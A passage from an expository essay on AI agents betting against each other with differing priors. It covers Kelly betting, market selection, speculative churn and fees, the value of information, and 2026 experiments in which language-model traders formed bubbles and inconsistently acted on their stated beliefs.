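The extension is weak when A and B have separate principals. By A's probability, B sells something worth 70 cents for 41, so B loses 29 cents, of which 28 go to the broker and one to A. By B's probability, A loses 29 cents instead. Each agent expects the other to bear the loss, so neither has a reason to change its beliefs to prevent it. If a sure loss for the pair were reason enough, A would also have to move its probability toward that of a stranger who was certain, for no good reason, that the Fed would never cut rates again.

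A and B can also avoid the broker without coming to agree on the probability. If they trade directly at 55 cents, each expects to gain 15 cents instead of the one cent they expect when trading through the broker. Once two risk-averse agents have traded as much as they want at a single price, each values one more contract at that price, so the broker has no difference in valuations left to exploit, even though their priors still differ.

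The argument is much stronger when one principal pays for both losses. A company that runs both agents loses 28 cents for certain each time one buys at 69 cents and the other sells at 41. It should match their orders internally or make both act on the same probability. But the argument doesn't show which probability to choose. Two agents that both used 0.1 would be safe from the broker but could still lose heavily to anyone with a better estimate.

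### How repeated bets move wealth

Who loses over many bets depends partly on how much the agents stake. An agent that maximises its expected money stakes all of it on every favourable bet, so its first loss ruins it. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses agents that maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a rule known as Kelly betting. For these agents, halving their wealth is as bad as doubling it is good, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

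If the price is m and the agent's probability p is higher, the agent spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on contracts. If p is lower, it stakes a fraction (m − p)/m of its wealth on the other side. The two sides match when the price equals the average of the agents' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. If A and B have $100 each, the price is 55 cents. A spends $33.33 on about 61 contracts, and B stakes $27.27 against them.

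*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, a blog post about how influence shifts within joint policies, describes an easier way to picture the result. Each agent divides all its money between two piles in proportion to its probabilities. A puts $70 on a cut and $30 on no cut, while B puts $40 on a cut and $60 on no cut. The agents then share the $200 in proportion to what each put on the winning pile. After a cut, A has 70/110 of the money, or $127.27, and B has $72.73. If there is no cut, A has $66.67 and B has $133.33. Kelly's formula gives the same amounts.

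For any number of agents, the rule is:

new share of wealth = old share × (probability the agent gave to what happened) ÷ (average of those probabilities, weighted by wealth)

This is Bayes's rule with shares of wealth in place of probabilities. An observer who initially thought A and B equally likely to be right, and updated after each decision, would give each agent a probability equal to its share of wealth.

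Since both agents' shares have the same divisor, it cancels out of their ratio. Each cut multiplies A's wealth relative to B's by 0.7/0.4, and each meeting without a cut multiplies it by 0.3/0.6. If the Fed really cuts rates at 60% of meetings, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.6 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.0585

per bet. After 100 independent bets, 60 of them won by A, the total is 5.85, and A has about 350 times as much money as B.

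Both agents expected to do far better. By its own probability, A should typically lead by about 100 million to one after 100 bets, and B by about 200 million to one. Anyone could see from the record that both were overconfident, but only B loses money. A exploits B even though A's belief is also wrong. An agent that assigned a probability of 0.6 would eventually take A's money as well.

However, luck can hide the difference for a long time. There is about an 18% chance that the Fed cuts at 55 or fewer of the 100 meetings, in which case B, the less accurate agent, is ahead. At eight meetings a year, 100 bets would take more than 12 years. An agent that bets on hundreds of unrelated questions could detect the difference much sooner.

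The transfer of money does improve the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with random beliefs that never changed, and the price still closely followed the observed frequency of the event. They also proved that, over any sequence of outcomes, the price's total logarithmic error exceeds any given agent's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the agent's starting share of wealth. For A or B, this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many bets they make. But with only two agents, the price ends up near A's 0.7, not at the true 0.6.

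### Smaller bets and learning agents

B loses nearly everything in this example partly because it bets too much. Once A has most of the money, the price is close to 70 cents, which is too high, so B is right to sell. B's wealth then grows by 14% per bet on average, but that growth comes from rare winning streaks. Because B stakes 43% of its money each time, its typical wealth shrinks by about 6% per bet. If B staked half as much, its typical wealth would grow by almost 2% per bet.

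Kets, Pennock and colleagues examined this effect more generally in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014). In one simulation, two traders assigned probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 to an event whose true probability was 0.6. With full Kelly bets, the trader who said 0.8 ended up with all the money and the price settled at 0.8. When both bet only a hundredth as much, both kept some of the money and the price averaged 0.6. Kets and colleagues conjecture a formula for the limit of very small bets, and it matches their simulations. Applied to A and B, the formula implies that B would keep a third of the money on average.

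Small bets don't protect an agent whose belief errs in the same direction as its opponent's but by more. If the true frequency were 0.75 and A believed 0.7 while B believed 0.4, A would beat B at any bet size, and Kets and colleagues proved that B's share of the wealth would fall to zero.

Learning protects B better. In the earlier example, A starts with a probability of 0.7 that the central bank is dovish rather than hawkish, and B starts with 0.4. Their forecasts converge as they update after each meeting, so their bets shrink. If the bank is dovish, A's wealth approaches 1.75 times B's, because A gave the truth 1.75 times the probability that B did (0.7/0.4). If the bank is hawkish, B ends up with twice as much as A. Different priors therefore cost the loser a limited amount, however long the betting lasts. A language model that returns to its original forecast in every new conversation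 lacks this protection.

### When markets drive out inaccurate agents

The market selection hypothesis is the idea that people with wrong beliefs lose money in markets until they hardly matter. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a version of it for agents that choose how much to save. Among agents with the same discount factor (the weight they give to the next period relative to this one), those that predict accurately end up with the wealth.

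In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to complete markets, where agents can trade on every possible event. They showed that if the total amount of goods in such an economy stays within limits, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) explains why attitudes to risk don't affect the outcome. Suppose the true frequency of cuts is 70%. A is certain that about 70% of all future meetings will end in a cut, and B is certain that the figure will be 40%. B will sell everything it would own in a future with 70% cuts, because it considers that future impossible, so it has nothing when that future arrives. The argument requires agents that plan over an infinite horizon. The traders that Kets and colleagues studied bet one round at a time, which is why caution can save them.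 Agents that follow fixed rules approved by a customer, such as those in the investing app Public, are more like these traders.

In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley define an agent's survival index as the logarithm of its discount factor minus the relative entropy of its beliefs, which measures how far they are from the truth. If the true frequency is 0.6, relative entropy is 0.0226 for A and 0.0811 for B. The difference, 0.0585, is the amount A gained per bet. An agent without the highest index loses everything in the long run.

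A more patient agent can therefore drive out a more accurate one. With logarithmic utility, an agent whose discount factor is 0.9 spends 10% of its wealth each period. If A's principal spends 10% and B's only 2%, A falls behind by about 0.085 per period from spending, which is more than it gains by betting. B then drives out A, and the price moves towards B's 0.4, further from the truth. Anything else that takes a share of an agent's wealth, such as a percentage fee, has the same effect.

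If two agents tie for the highest index, neither is wiped out for good. Each holds nearly all the wealth some of the time, and the price keeps moving back and forth between the probabilities they assign. A and B would tie if they were equally patient and the Fed cut rates at about 55.3% of meetings.

Inaccurate agents can also survive for other reasons:

- **Missing markets.** If agents can't trade on every event, optimists may push asset prices so high that accurate agents prefer to spend their money now. The accurate agents save less and eventually disappear, as Blume and Easley showed. Prediction markets list contracts on only some events, so they aren't complete.
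- **Different preferences.** Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that less accurate agents can survive or even dominate if their aversion to risk is separate from their willingness to postpone spending. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on this work, explains that an optimist holds more of a risky asset and so earns more of the premium for bearing risk. It may also save more because it expects high returns. The premium matters for an agent that buys shares, but A and B's contract needn't offer one.
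- **New arrivals.** *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes an economy in which new people with random priors replace existing ones, and beliefs never converge. New AI models could have the same effect if each release brought agents with new priors and fresh money.

Given these exceptions, market selection is a poor reason to expect inaccurate AI agents to disappear soon. A principal can also keep a losing agent in the market by adding money to its account.

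### Losing to an agent that knows more

B can lose steadily even if its prior is exactly right. Suppose A and B trade a contract that pays $1 if the Fed cuts rates at its next meeting. Both start with a probability of 0.5, and the Fed does cut half the time. Before each meeting, only A sees a signal, which is good with probability 0.8 if a cut is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. After a good signal, A's probability rises to 0.8 and it offers to buy at 65 cents. B still values the contract at 50 cents, so it sells, expecting to gain 15 cents, but it loses 15 cents on average. After a bad signal, A's probability falls to 0.2 and it offers to sell at 35 cents. B buys and again loses 15 cents on average.

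This differs from the loss B suffers when it says 0.4 and the true frequency is 0.6. B's record shows which problem it has:

| | B's prior is inaccurate | A is better informed |
|---|---|---|
| What B says before each meeting | 40% | 50% |
| How often the Fed cuts | 60% | 50% |
| How often it cuts when A wants to buy | 60% | 80% |
| Which side B takes | Always sells | Sells after good signals, buys after bad ones |
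| What B should do | Doubt its own prior and revise it using the record | Allow for what A's offer reveals |

A principal who checked only whether B's forecasts matched the frequency of cuts would miss the problem in the right-hand column. Changing B's prior wouldn't solve it either, because B still wouldn't know when A has news. B should instead infer from an offer of 65 cents that A has received a good signal, and so value the contract at 80 cents and refuse to sell. If instead B's prior is inaccurate and A has no private information, B can infer nothing from A's offer. B should then move towards A's probability only as far as A's record, or the way A acquired its prior, suggests that A is more accurate.

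Better information doesn't always make an agent richer. If prices already reveal everything the informed traders know, the others can learn it for free. *Market Competition and Selection* also cites a model in which traders pay for information and the uninformed survive. Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, found that how agents gather information affects their chances of survival, and that the effect depends on the nature of the information. The amount of noise in the market matters too.

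When B can't work out what the other side knows, it can give its own belief less weight. One way is to stake only a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount, as many gamblers do. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is the same as making a full Kelly bet with the probability λp + (1 − λ)m, a weighted average of the agent's belief p and the market price m. Under their assumptions, an agent whose belief rests on t observations, and who thinks the market's rests on t′, should set λ to t/(t + t′). If B's belief is 0.4 after studying 20 past meetings, and it thinks the market price of 0.55 reflects 60, it should make a full Kelly bet with the probability 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.55, or about 0.51.

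Most forecasters would probably gain by giving their own predictions less weight and the consensus more. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, a simple average of all predictions beat 99.7% of the participants. The working paper *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the models of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley to agents whose beliefs depend partly on the market consensus. It gives conditions under which the agents' opposite biases cancel out instead of one agent ending up with nearly all the wealth.

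Averaging with the price works less well when one informed agent sets the price. If A offers 65 cents and B gives equal weight to that price and its own probability of 0.5, B gets 0.575 and still sells. B bets half as much as it would without averaging, so it loses half as much, but it would stop selling only if it inferred that A has good news.

Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest a safeguard for an agent that doesn't know whether its prior or its information is at fault. The agent starts by giving equal weight to its own forecasts and the market's, then shifts weight to whichever proves more accurate. This is equivalent to setting half its money aside and making Kelly bets with the rest, so before fees it can never lose more than half its starting wealth.

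## When does betting become churn and waste resources?

An agent that keeps half its money out of the market limits its losses before fees, but it pays more in total fees with every trade. How much A and B waste therefore depends on both how often they trade and how far apart their beliefs are. Even a large disagreement produces only one trade if it doesn't change.

Under the conditions in Morris's 1994 paper, agents who have already made all the bets they want will trade again on public news only if they disagree about how far it shifts the odds. Suppose A and B have made their full Kelly bets, with A buying about 61 contracts at 55 cents. If an inflation figure then leads both to multiply their odds of a rate cut by 7/3, the price rises to 74 cents, but they don't trade any more contracts.

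If A had found the figure informative and B had not, A would have bought more contracts from B. If B had come to agree with A a day later, B would have bought many of them back. Churn comes from beliefs that keep shifting relative to each other in this way.

### A share that never finds a permanent owner

The classic example is in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978). Two types of investor trade a share that pays a dividend of $1 or nothing in each period. Both types have the same information, but each is certain of its own rule for predicting the next dividend from the latest one. Neither type minds risk, each has enough money to buy every share, and both value $1 next period at 75 cents today. Nobody may sell short (sell a borrowed share in the hope of buying it back for less).

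| | After no dividend | After a $1 dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1's probability that the next dividend is $1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Type 2's probability that the next dividend is $1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Value to type 1 of holding the share forever | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Value to type 2 of holding the share forever | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Market price | $1.85 | $2.08 |
| Who owns the share | Type 1 | Type 2 |

Type 2 would pay more than type 1 to hold the share forever, whatever the latest dividend, but type 1 would still sometimes buy it to resell. If type 2 always owned the share, its price would be $1.45 after no dividend and $1.91 after a dividend. Type 1 could then buy at $1.45, wait for the first $1 dividend, and sell to type 2 at $1.91. Allowing for the wait, type 1 values each dollar received at that moment at 60 cents, so the plan is worth 0.6 × ($1 + $1.91), or about $1.75.

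Type 1 therefore bids the price after no dividend up to $1.75. Type 2 can now resell at that price when dividends stop, which makes the share worth $2.03 to type 2 after a dividend. This in turn raises what type 1 will pay, and so on. If p₀ is the price after no dividend and p₁ the price after a dividend, the process ends when

p₀ = 0.75 × [1/2 × p₀ + 1/2 × (1 + p₁)]

p₁ = 0.75 × [1/4 × p₀ + 3/4 × (1 + p₁)].

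The solution is p₀ = 24/13 and p₁ = 27/13, which are 27% and 9% above the most anyone would pay to hold the share forever (16/11 and 21/11). When type 1 buys, it is mainly waiting for a dividend that type 2 will take as a sign of more dividends.

The share changes hands whenever the dividend changes. This happens in 57% of periods if type 1 is right about the probabilities, and in 29% if type 2 is right. The company pays the same dividends whoever owns the share, so the trading produces nothing. Neither type can avoid this trading by being patient. Each expects only an ordinary return at these prices, and would expect a loss if it bought and never sold. Harrison and Kreps note that selling after one period always earns the ordinary return but "leads to much churning of the portfolio".

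They also say that risk aversion and trading costs would push investors towards buying and holding. If we add fees to their example, the share keeps changing hands as long as the buyer's and seller's fees together stay below 2/11 of a dollar (about 18 cents, or a tenth of the price). Above that, type 2 keeps the share permanently. With combined fees of 10 cents, the investors trade as often as they would without fees, and the fees use up 5% of all dividends if type 2 is right and 13% if type 1 is.

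The high prices depend on the ban on short selling, which keeps pessimists from pushing the price down. The example also assumes that everyone correctly foresees the price in every situation, an assumption Harrison and Kreps themselves call heroic. On a prediction market, B can take the "No" side, so prices are less likely to exceed everyone's valuation. But A and B could still trade back and forth as long as their beliefs keep shifting relative to each other.

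### Whether learning ends the trading

Harrison and Kreps's investors are certain of their rules, so they never learn from the dividends. *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (Morris, 1995) examines investors who do learn. In its model, each period independently pays a dividend with the same unknown probability. After s dividends in t periods, trader 1 gives the next dividend a probability of (s + 1)/(t + 2), and trader 2 gives it (s + 1/2)/(t + 1). Both formulas follow from standard ways of representing ignorance.

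Both traders start with a forecast of 0.5, but trader 2's forecast then stays closer to the record. Trader 2 is therefore more optimistic than trader 1 when more than half the periods have paid a dividend, and less optimistic when fewer than half have. Although the traders start with the same forecast, at an interest rate of 5% the first price is 8% above what either would pay to hold the share forever, because each might later sell to the other. This premium shrinks to zero as the traders learn.

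A trader who starts out more optimistic can become the less optimistic one. In another of Morris's examples, trader 1 thinks the true frequency of dividends is either 1/5 or 4/5, and trader 2 thinks it is either 1/5 or 3/5. Each considers its two possibilities equally likely, so they begin with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4. After three dividends in six periods, trader 1 is still at 0.5, because that record is equally likely under 1/5 and 4/5. Trader 2 has risen to 0.51, because the same record is more likely under 3/5 than under 1/5.

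Morris shows that the share in the model could always change hands again. *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Beker and Espino, 2008) overstates this result by saying that the share always does change hands again at some later date. If the true frequency of dividends is 60%, trader 2 will almost certainly end up owning the share for good. If it is exactly 50%, the share keeps changing hands, but more and more rarely. On average, it does so three or four times in the first 100 periods and fewer than 40 times in the first 10,000. The traders' disagreements also become tiny. After 60 dividends in 100 periods, their forecasts differ by a tenth of a percentage point, so even a small fee could prevent a trade.

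Beker and Espino show that trade caused by different priors can die out completely. Their agents dislike risk, live forever, are equally patient, and can trade on every possible outcome. If every agent knows that the outcomes are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no agent's prior rules out the true distribution, then their holdings settle down with probability one.

The agents' holdings depend on their current probabilities and on how well each prior has predicted the data so far relative to the others. Under these conditions, the probabilities and the priors' relative performance both stop changing. In one example, the true probability is 1/2, and the second agent's prior puts 1.5 times as much weight on values near 1/2 as the first agent's does. If they start out equally rich, the second ends up consuming 1.5 times as much as the first, and neither has a reason to trade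 again.

This is a challenge to economists who explain the volume of trade in financial markets by different priors. In an earlier draft, Beker and Espino (2007) quote two of them, Hong and Stein, who argue that investors' needs for cash and for rebalancing are far too small to explain tens of trillions of dollars of trade. According to Beker and Espino, different priors can produce lasting trade only if at least one of the following is true:

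- **No agent learns the true probabilities.** A and B would keep betting forever if they never revised their 0.7 and 0.4 and the Fed cut rates at about 55.3% of meetings, so that neither drove the other out.
- **Some agent doesn't know that the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.** In one example, both agents wrongly think the probabilities drift over time. They start at 0.27 and 0.73 and approach the true 0.5 so slowly that they are still 5 points apart after 100 rounds. The bets become very small, but they add up, and each agent holds nearly all the wealth again and again.
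- **The true probabilities change over time.**

All three probably apply to AI agents that bet on interest rates. The chance of a cut changes with the economy, nobody is sure how to model it, and a language model with fixed weights doesn't learn between conversations. So the theorem gives little reason to expect such agents to stop trading. Fees might stop them sooner. A charge of 2 cents a side would end the betting in the second case after 156 rounds.

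### Fees, risk and idle money

Suppose each side pays a fee of 2 cents per contract, as at Robinhood in August 2026. A will buy only if the price is more than 2 cents below its probability, and B will sell only if the price is more than 2 cents above its own. So they can trade whenever their probabilities differ by more than 0.04, and each contract they trade costs them 4 cents in total.

Suppose agent A thinks an event has a probability of 0.58, agent B thinks it is 0.52, and they swap estimates every day. A single contract on the event can then pass between them daily. Each time, they expect a joint gain of 2 cents after 4 cents in fees. After 20 trades, they have paid 80 cents in fees for a contract that will pay at most $1. Some of the fees are profit for the exchange, so society loses less than the pair does.

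Random variation in language models' answers can cause the same churn. Suppose A and B are copies of one model whose answers are normally distributed around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If each acts on a single answer, they will differ by more than 0.04, enough to trade, 57% of the time and lose an average of 2.3 cents per occasion. If each first averages 25 independent answers, they will trade less than once in 200 occasions.

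Cheap computation could therefore lower or raise the total that agents pay in fees. The total falls if agents use the computation to steady their answers, and rises if they use it to reconsider their positions every minute instead of every day. Lowering the fee on each trade can also move the total either way. At 1 cent a side, the two copies that act on single answers would trade 78% of the time and together lose 1.6 cents per occasion. At 5 cents a side, they would trade only 16% of the time but lose the same amount. They would lose the most at fees in between.

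Bets also create risk. Suppose we judge A and B's first Kelly bets by a probability of 0.55, which makes the price fair. Each agent still has $100 on average, but A ends up with either $127.27 or $66.67. A Kelly bettor would value A's gamble the same as a certain $95.14, and B's the same as a certain $95.53. By this measure, the added risk costs the pair $9.33, while fees of 4 cents per contract on about 61 contracts cost them $2.42. Both agents still think the bet is worth the risk, because each judges it by its own probability.

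Cheap computation should reduce the risk per dollar staked because it lets an agent study more questions and spread its stake across them. If an agent divides its stake equally among 100 similar bets on unrelated questions, the typical swing in its total return is a tenth of what it would be if it staked everything on one bet. But its principal might respond by letting it stake more.

The last of these costs comes from idle money. Kalshi's users pay in advance, so each contract ties up $1 of the pair's money. If A and B could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange paid no interest, a contract that ran for a year would cost them another 4 cents. Trading the contract back and forth doesn't add to this cost, because the seller gets money back when the buyer pays. Cheaper computation would affect this cost only indirectly, by letting agents hold positions on more questions at once.

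### Research that only moves money

Agents may also spend money to find out what will happen. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everyone will learn in time, such as tomorrow's weather or the Federal Reserve's next decision. Discovery reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a material.

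In Hirshleifer's example, everyone in a community has the same beliefs and the same amount of corn. Each person will have 200 units next year in one state of the world (say, good weather) and 80 in the other (bad weather). People can trade claims to next year's corn, and each claim pays in only one kind of weather. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays in good weather and 0.5 if it pays in bad weather.

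If one person secretly learns that the weather will be good, he can sell his claim to 80 units of bad-weather corn for 40 units of today's corn, then use those to buy 133 more units of good-weather corn. If everyone learns it at once, nobody will buy bad-weather corn, and everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway. Each person would therefore pay to be the only one with the forecast, even though it is worth nothing to the community.

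A public forecast can even do harm if it comes before people have insured themselves. The company in the earlier example couldn't have hedged against the Fed's decision if everyone had already known it. Hirshleifer showed that in such cases people who dislike risk would pay to keep the information from coming out.

Forecasts are more useful when people can act on them. If everyone knows the weather will be good, they can all invest in producing more good-weather corn. But secret knowledge may not improve production at all. In a version of the example with investment, the informed person keeps investing in bad-weather corn, knowing it will be worthless, because others will still pay more for it.

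Different beliefs make the waste worse, because each person expects new evidence to prove them right. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces information worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure their horse is the fastest expects to win $90 from betting on it, which isn't enough to pay for the race. But several owners who are each sure of their own horse will share the cost.

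A and B face a similar temptation. Suppose either could buy a perfect forecast of the Fed's decision while the price stayed at 55 cents. Without the forecast, each expects to gain 15 cents per contract. With it, A would expect to gain 48 cents and B 51, so A would pay up to 33 cents for the forecast and B up to 36. If both bought it, they would have nothing left to bet on, and would have spent up to 69 cents per contract to learn what the Fed was about to announce. The forecast could still help a company plan ahead if the market price revealed it early enough.

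Cheaper computation wouldn't necessarily reduce this spending. Suppose $100 will go to whichever agent first works out what some news means, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the computing power they all buy. If two agents each buy the most profitable amount, they will spend $25 apiece, whatever the price of computing. If the price falls by 90%, they buy ten times as much. With n agents, the total is $100 × (n − 1)/n, so ten agents would spend $90. In this model, cheaper computation raises total spending if it brings in more competitors. It would also produce better forecasts, but these would have social value only if someone could use them.

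### Races for speed

When the inflation figure moved the price from 55 cents to 74, A and B had no reason to trade. But if B had left an open offer to sell at 56 cents, B would hurry to cancel it while other traders hurried to accept it. A trader who accepted before B cancelled would gain about 18 cents a contract at B's expense. This race doesn't require different priors, because everyone may agree that the contract is now worth 74 cents.

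Trading firms invest in faster equipment to win races like this on stock exchanges. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes these races to the design of the exchanges, which process orders continuously and one at a time, so even a tiny lead decides who wins.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured how much is at stake in high-frequency trading races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Ordinary exchange data show only the winner of a race, so they used the messages trading firms send to the exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their data cover 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, according to the NBER's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

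Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about 20% of all trading volume. Six firms had more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but together the races acted like a tax of 50 cents on every $10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets. The firms may spend more or less than that competing for it.

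Cheaper language models should have little effect on races that last millionths of a second, because the models are far too slow for them. They are better suited to races to interpret information, such as a long speech by a central banker. If many agents can do this within seconds, it could become worth paying to be slightly faster than the rest there too. An agent that leaves offers open while it waits for its next scheduled check would be easy to exploit.

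## What have experiments with AI traders found?

In theory, agents with different priors will bet with each other, and agents with a common prior won't, whatever they have learned privately. Researchers can test this with language models because they can record each agent's beliefs and trades in a simulated market. In experiments from 2026, many models traded more than the no-trade theorem allows, but the results don't show that different priors were the reason.

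### Disagreement and trading volume

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built a stock market in which every trader was a language model. They tested 14 models, and each market had either 20 copies of one model or 24 agents split evenly between two models. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 20 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14 units. The average dividend, 0.7, is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout, and the experimenters told every agent this in its instructions. As in Harrison and Kreps's example, nobody could sell short.

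In each period, the agents wrote notes to themselves, forecast the share price at four dates up to ten periods ahead, and submitted orders. Agents that know what a share is worth, and have no special need for cash or safety, have little reason to trade it. Some models seem to have traded very little, if at all. Copies of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept the price at or very near 14, and in any given period, every copy's portfolio had practically the same value. Dividends were random, so the values would almost certainly have diverged if the copies had held different numbers of shares.

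Copies of other models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, typically priced the share more than 10 units away from its value, despite what they knew about it. Across all the models, the average price rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back, and trading peaked at about the same time as the price. When the price was above 14, the agents wrote more often in their notes about buying a share to resell it for more, which is the motive for trading in Harrison and Kreps's model.

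Ouyang and Sui measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the agents' average forecasts. After controlling for differences between periods, runs and types of market, a one-unit increase in disagreement was associated with 216.8 more units of trading. The t-statistic was 2.77, so this association is unlikely to be due to chance.

One unit is a very large increase, though. The slopes and intercepts that Ouyang and Sui report imply that disagreement averaged only about 0.044 on the same scale, and that trading volume averaged about 75. Average disagreement would then account for 9 or 10 of those 75 units of volume, or about an eighth. By the same estimate, the rest of the trading would have happened even if every agent had made the same average forecast. Some of it may come from habits unrelated to forecasts. For example, agents were about 3 percentage points more likely to be net sellers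 when the price was above what they had paid, even after allowing for what they expected the price to do next.

Bubbles could also explain the link between disagreement and volume. Volume here is the amount of money that changes hands, so it rises in a bubble even if the agents trade the same number of shares. If bubbles also make the forecasts differ more, disagreement and volume will rise together without one causing the other.

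### Whether agents act on the beliefs they state

A forecast is evidence of an agent's prior only if the agent acts on it. In Ouyang and Sui's market, an agent whose forecast of the current price implied a return 10 percentage points higher was 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. For forecasts ten periods ahead, the figure was about 2 points. Ouyang and Sui consider this link between forecasts and trades much stronger than the one other researchers have found among human investors. However, those investors faced fees and distractions that the simulated market lacked.

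Experiments with games found a weaker link between models' stated beliefs and their actions. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested three models, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, in games with hidden information. The models scored between 0.05 and 0.24 on a scale where 0 means that actions match stated beliefs only as often as chance and 1 means that they always match. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise describes "broken links" between what models observe, what they believe and what they do.

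The way the experimenters asked for forecasts and orders may explain much of the difference. Ouyang and Sui's agents gave both in one response, with the forecasts first, and a language model's later words depend heavily on its earlier ones. *Instrumenting Failure* asked for the belief and the action in separate calls, and names the change of framing between them as the main alternative explanation for its low scores. An agent in a trading app may never state a probability, which leaves its orders as the only evidence of its beliefs. If someone asks it for a forecast in a separate conversation, it may give a number that it wouldn't trade on.

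### Bubbles and profits in mixed markets

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated an experiment that economists had run with people and published in 2008. Six agents acted as advisers to pension funds and forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. They didn't trade. A formula set each period's price from their forecasts for the next one:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

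The 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05, or 60, which is the asset's fundamental price. But if everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so high forecasts largely come true. The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula. They earned up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if they were off by 7 or more.

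Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. They counted a run as a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental price, for at least three periods.

| Who made the forecasts | Runs | Share of runs with a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Six copies of o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think or Qwen3-14B | 6 to 20 per model | 100% |
| Six copies of Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% |
| Six copies of any of the other ten models | 6 to 20 per model | 0% |
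| Six people, in the original experiment | 6 | 83% |
| Six different models | 50 | 52% |

Of the six models in the last row, only OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in markets made up of their own copies. In the same kind of market, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had forecast 60 or very close to it. The runs with all six models together differed only in their random seeds, but some stayed near 60 throughout, while others were fairly calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed. Each model's behavior among its copies was therefore not enough to predict how the six would behave together.

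Saxena and colleagues put a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B to study how capable models respond to less capable ones. Each of the more capable models began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini did this gradually, by blending the trend with the fundamental price. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on that.

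| Sixth agent | Its average earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwen agents | Periods for the first bubble to reach its peak | Periods for the price to halve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| A sixth Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Of the two stronger models, only Gemini-3-Flash profited from the weaker Qwen agents and raised volatility. It earned more than they did and made the bubbles shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini earned less than the Qwen agents and made the bubbles form and burst more slowly.

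Gemini-3-Flash gained from predicting the Qwen agents' mistakes, which Saxena and colleagues describe as exploiting them, but it didn't take their money, because each agent's pay depended only on its own accuracy. The Qwen agents earned just 4% less alongside Gemini-3-Flash than alongside GPT-5 Mini. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had better information. Its explanations sometimes mentioned the price formula, which wasn't in the instructions, and it could identify the original experiment when asked, so it had probably read about the experiment in training. As described earlier, this makes it difficult to call a trained model's beliefs a prior, since what looks like a better prior may be private information.

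### Reading information from other agents' trades

The no-trade theorem requires agents to work out what others know from the trades they offer. Galanis tested this ability directly in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Three agents with private signals took turns trading a contract that paid 0 or 1, depending on three signals that were each equally likely to be Yes or No. All the agents knew this, so they had a common prior.

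The agents traded with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as agents buy. Under its pricing rule, an agent that cares only about its current turn does best by moving the price to its own probability that the contract will pay. The next agent can therefore learn something from each trade. Suppose the contract pays only if all three signals are Yes, and all three are. Agent 1 sees its own Yes and moves the price to 0.25, the chance that the other two are also Yes. If it had seen No, it would have moved the price to 0. Agent 2 infers that the first signal is Yes, sees that its own is too, and moves the price to 0.5. Agent 3 infers that both other signals are Yes, sees its own Yes, and moves the price to 1.

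This was the second hardest of four versions. In the hardest, each agent sees the other two agents' signals but not its own, and the contract pays only if exactly two signals are Yes. All three are Yes again, so the contract pays nothing. The agents can work this out as follows:

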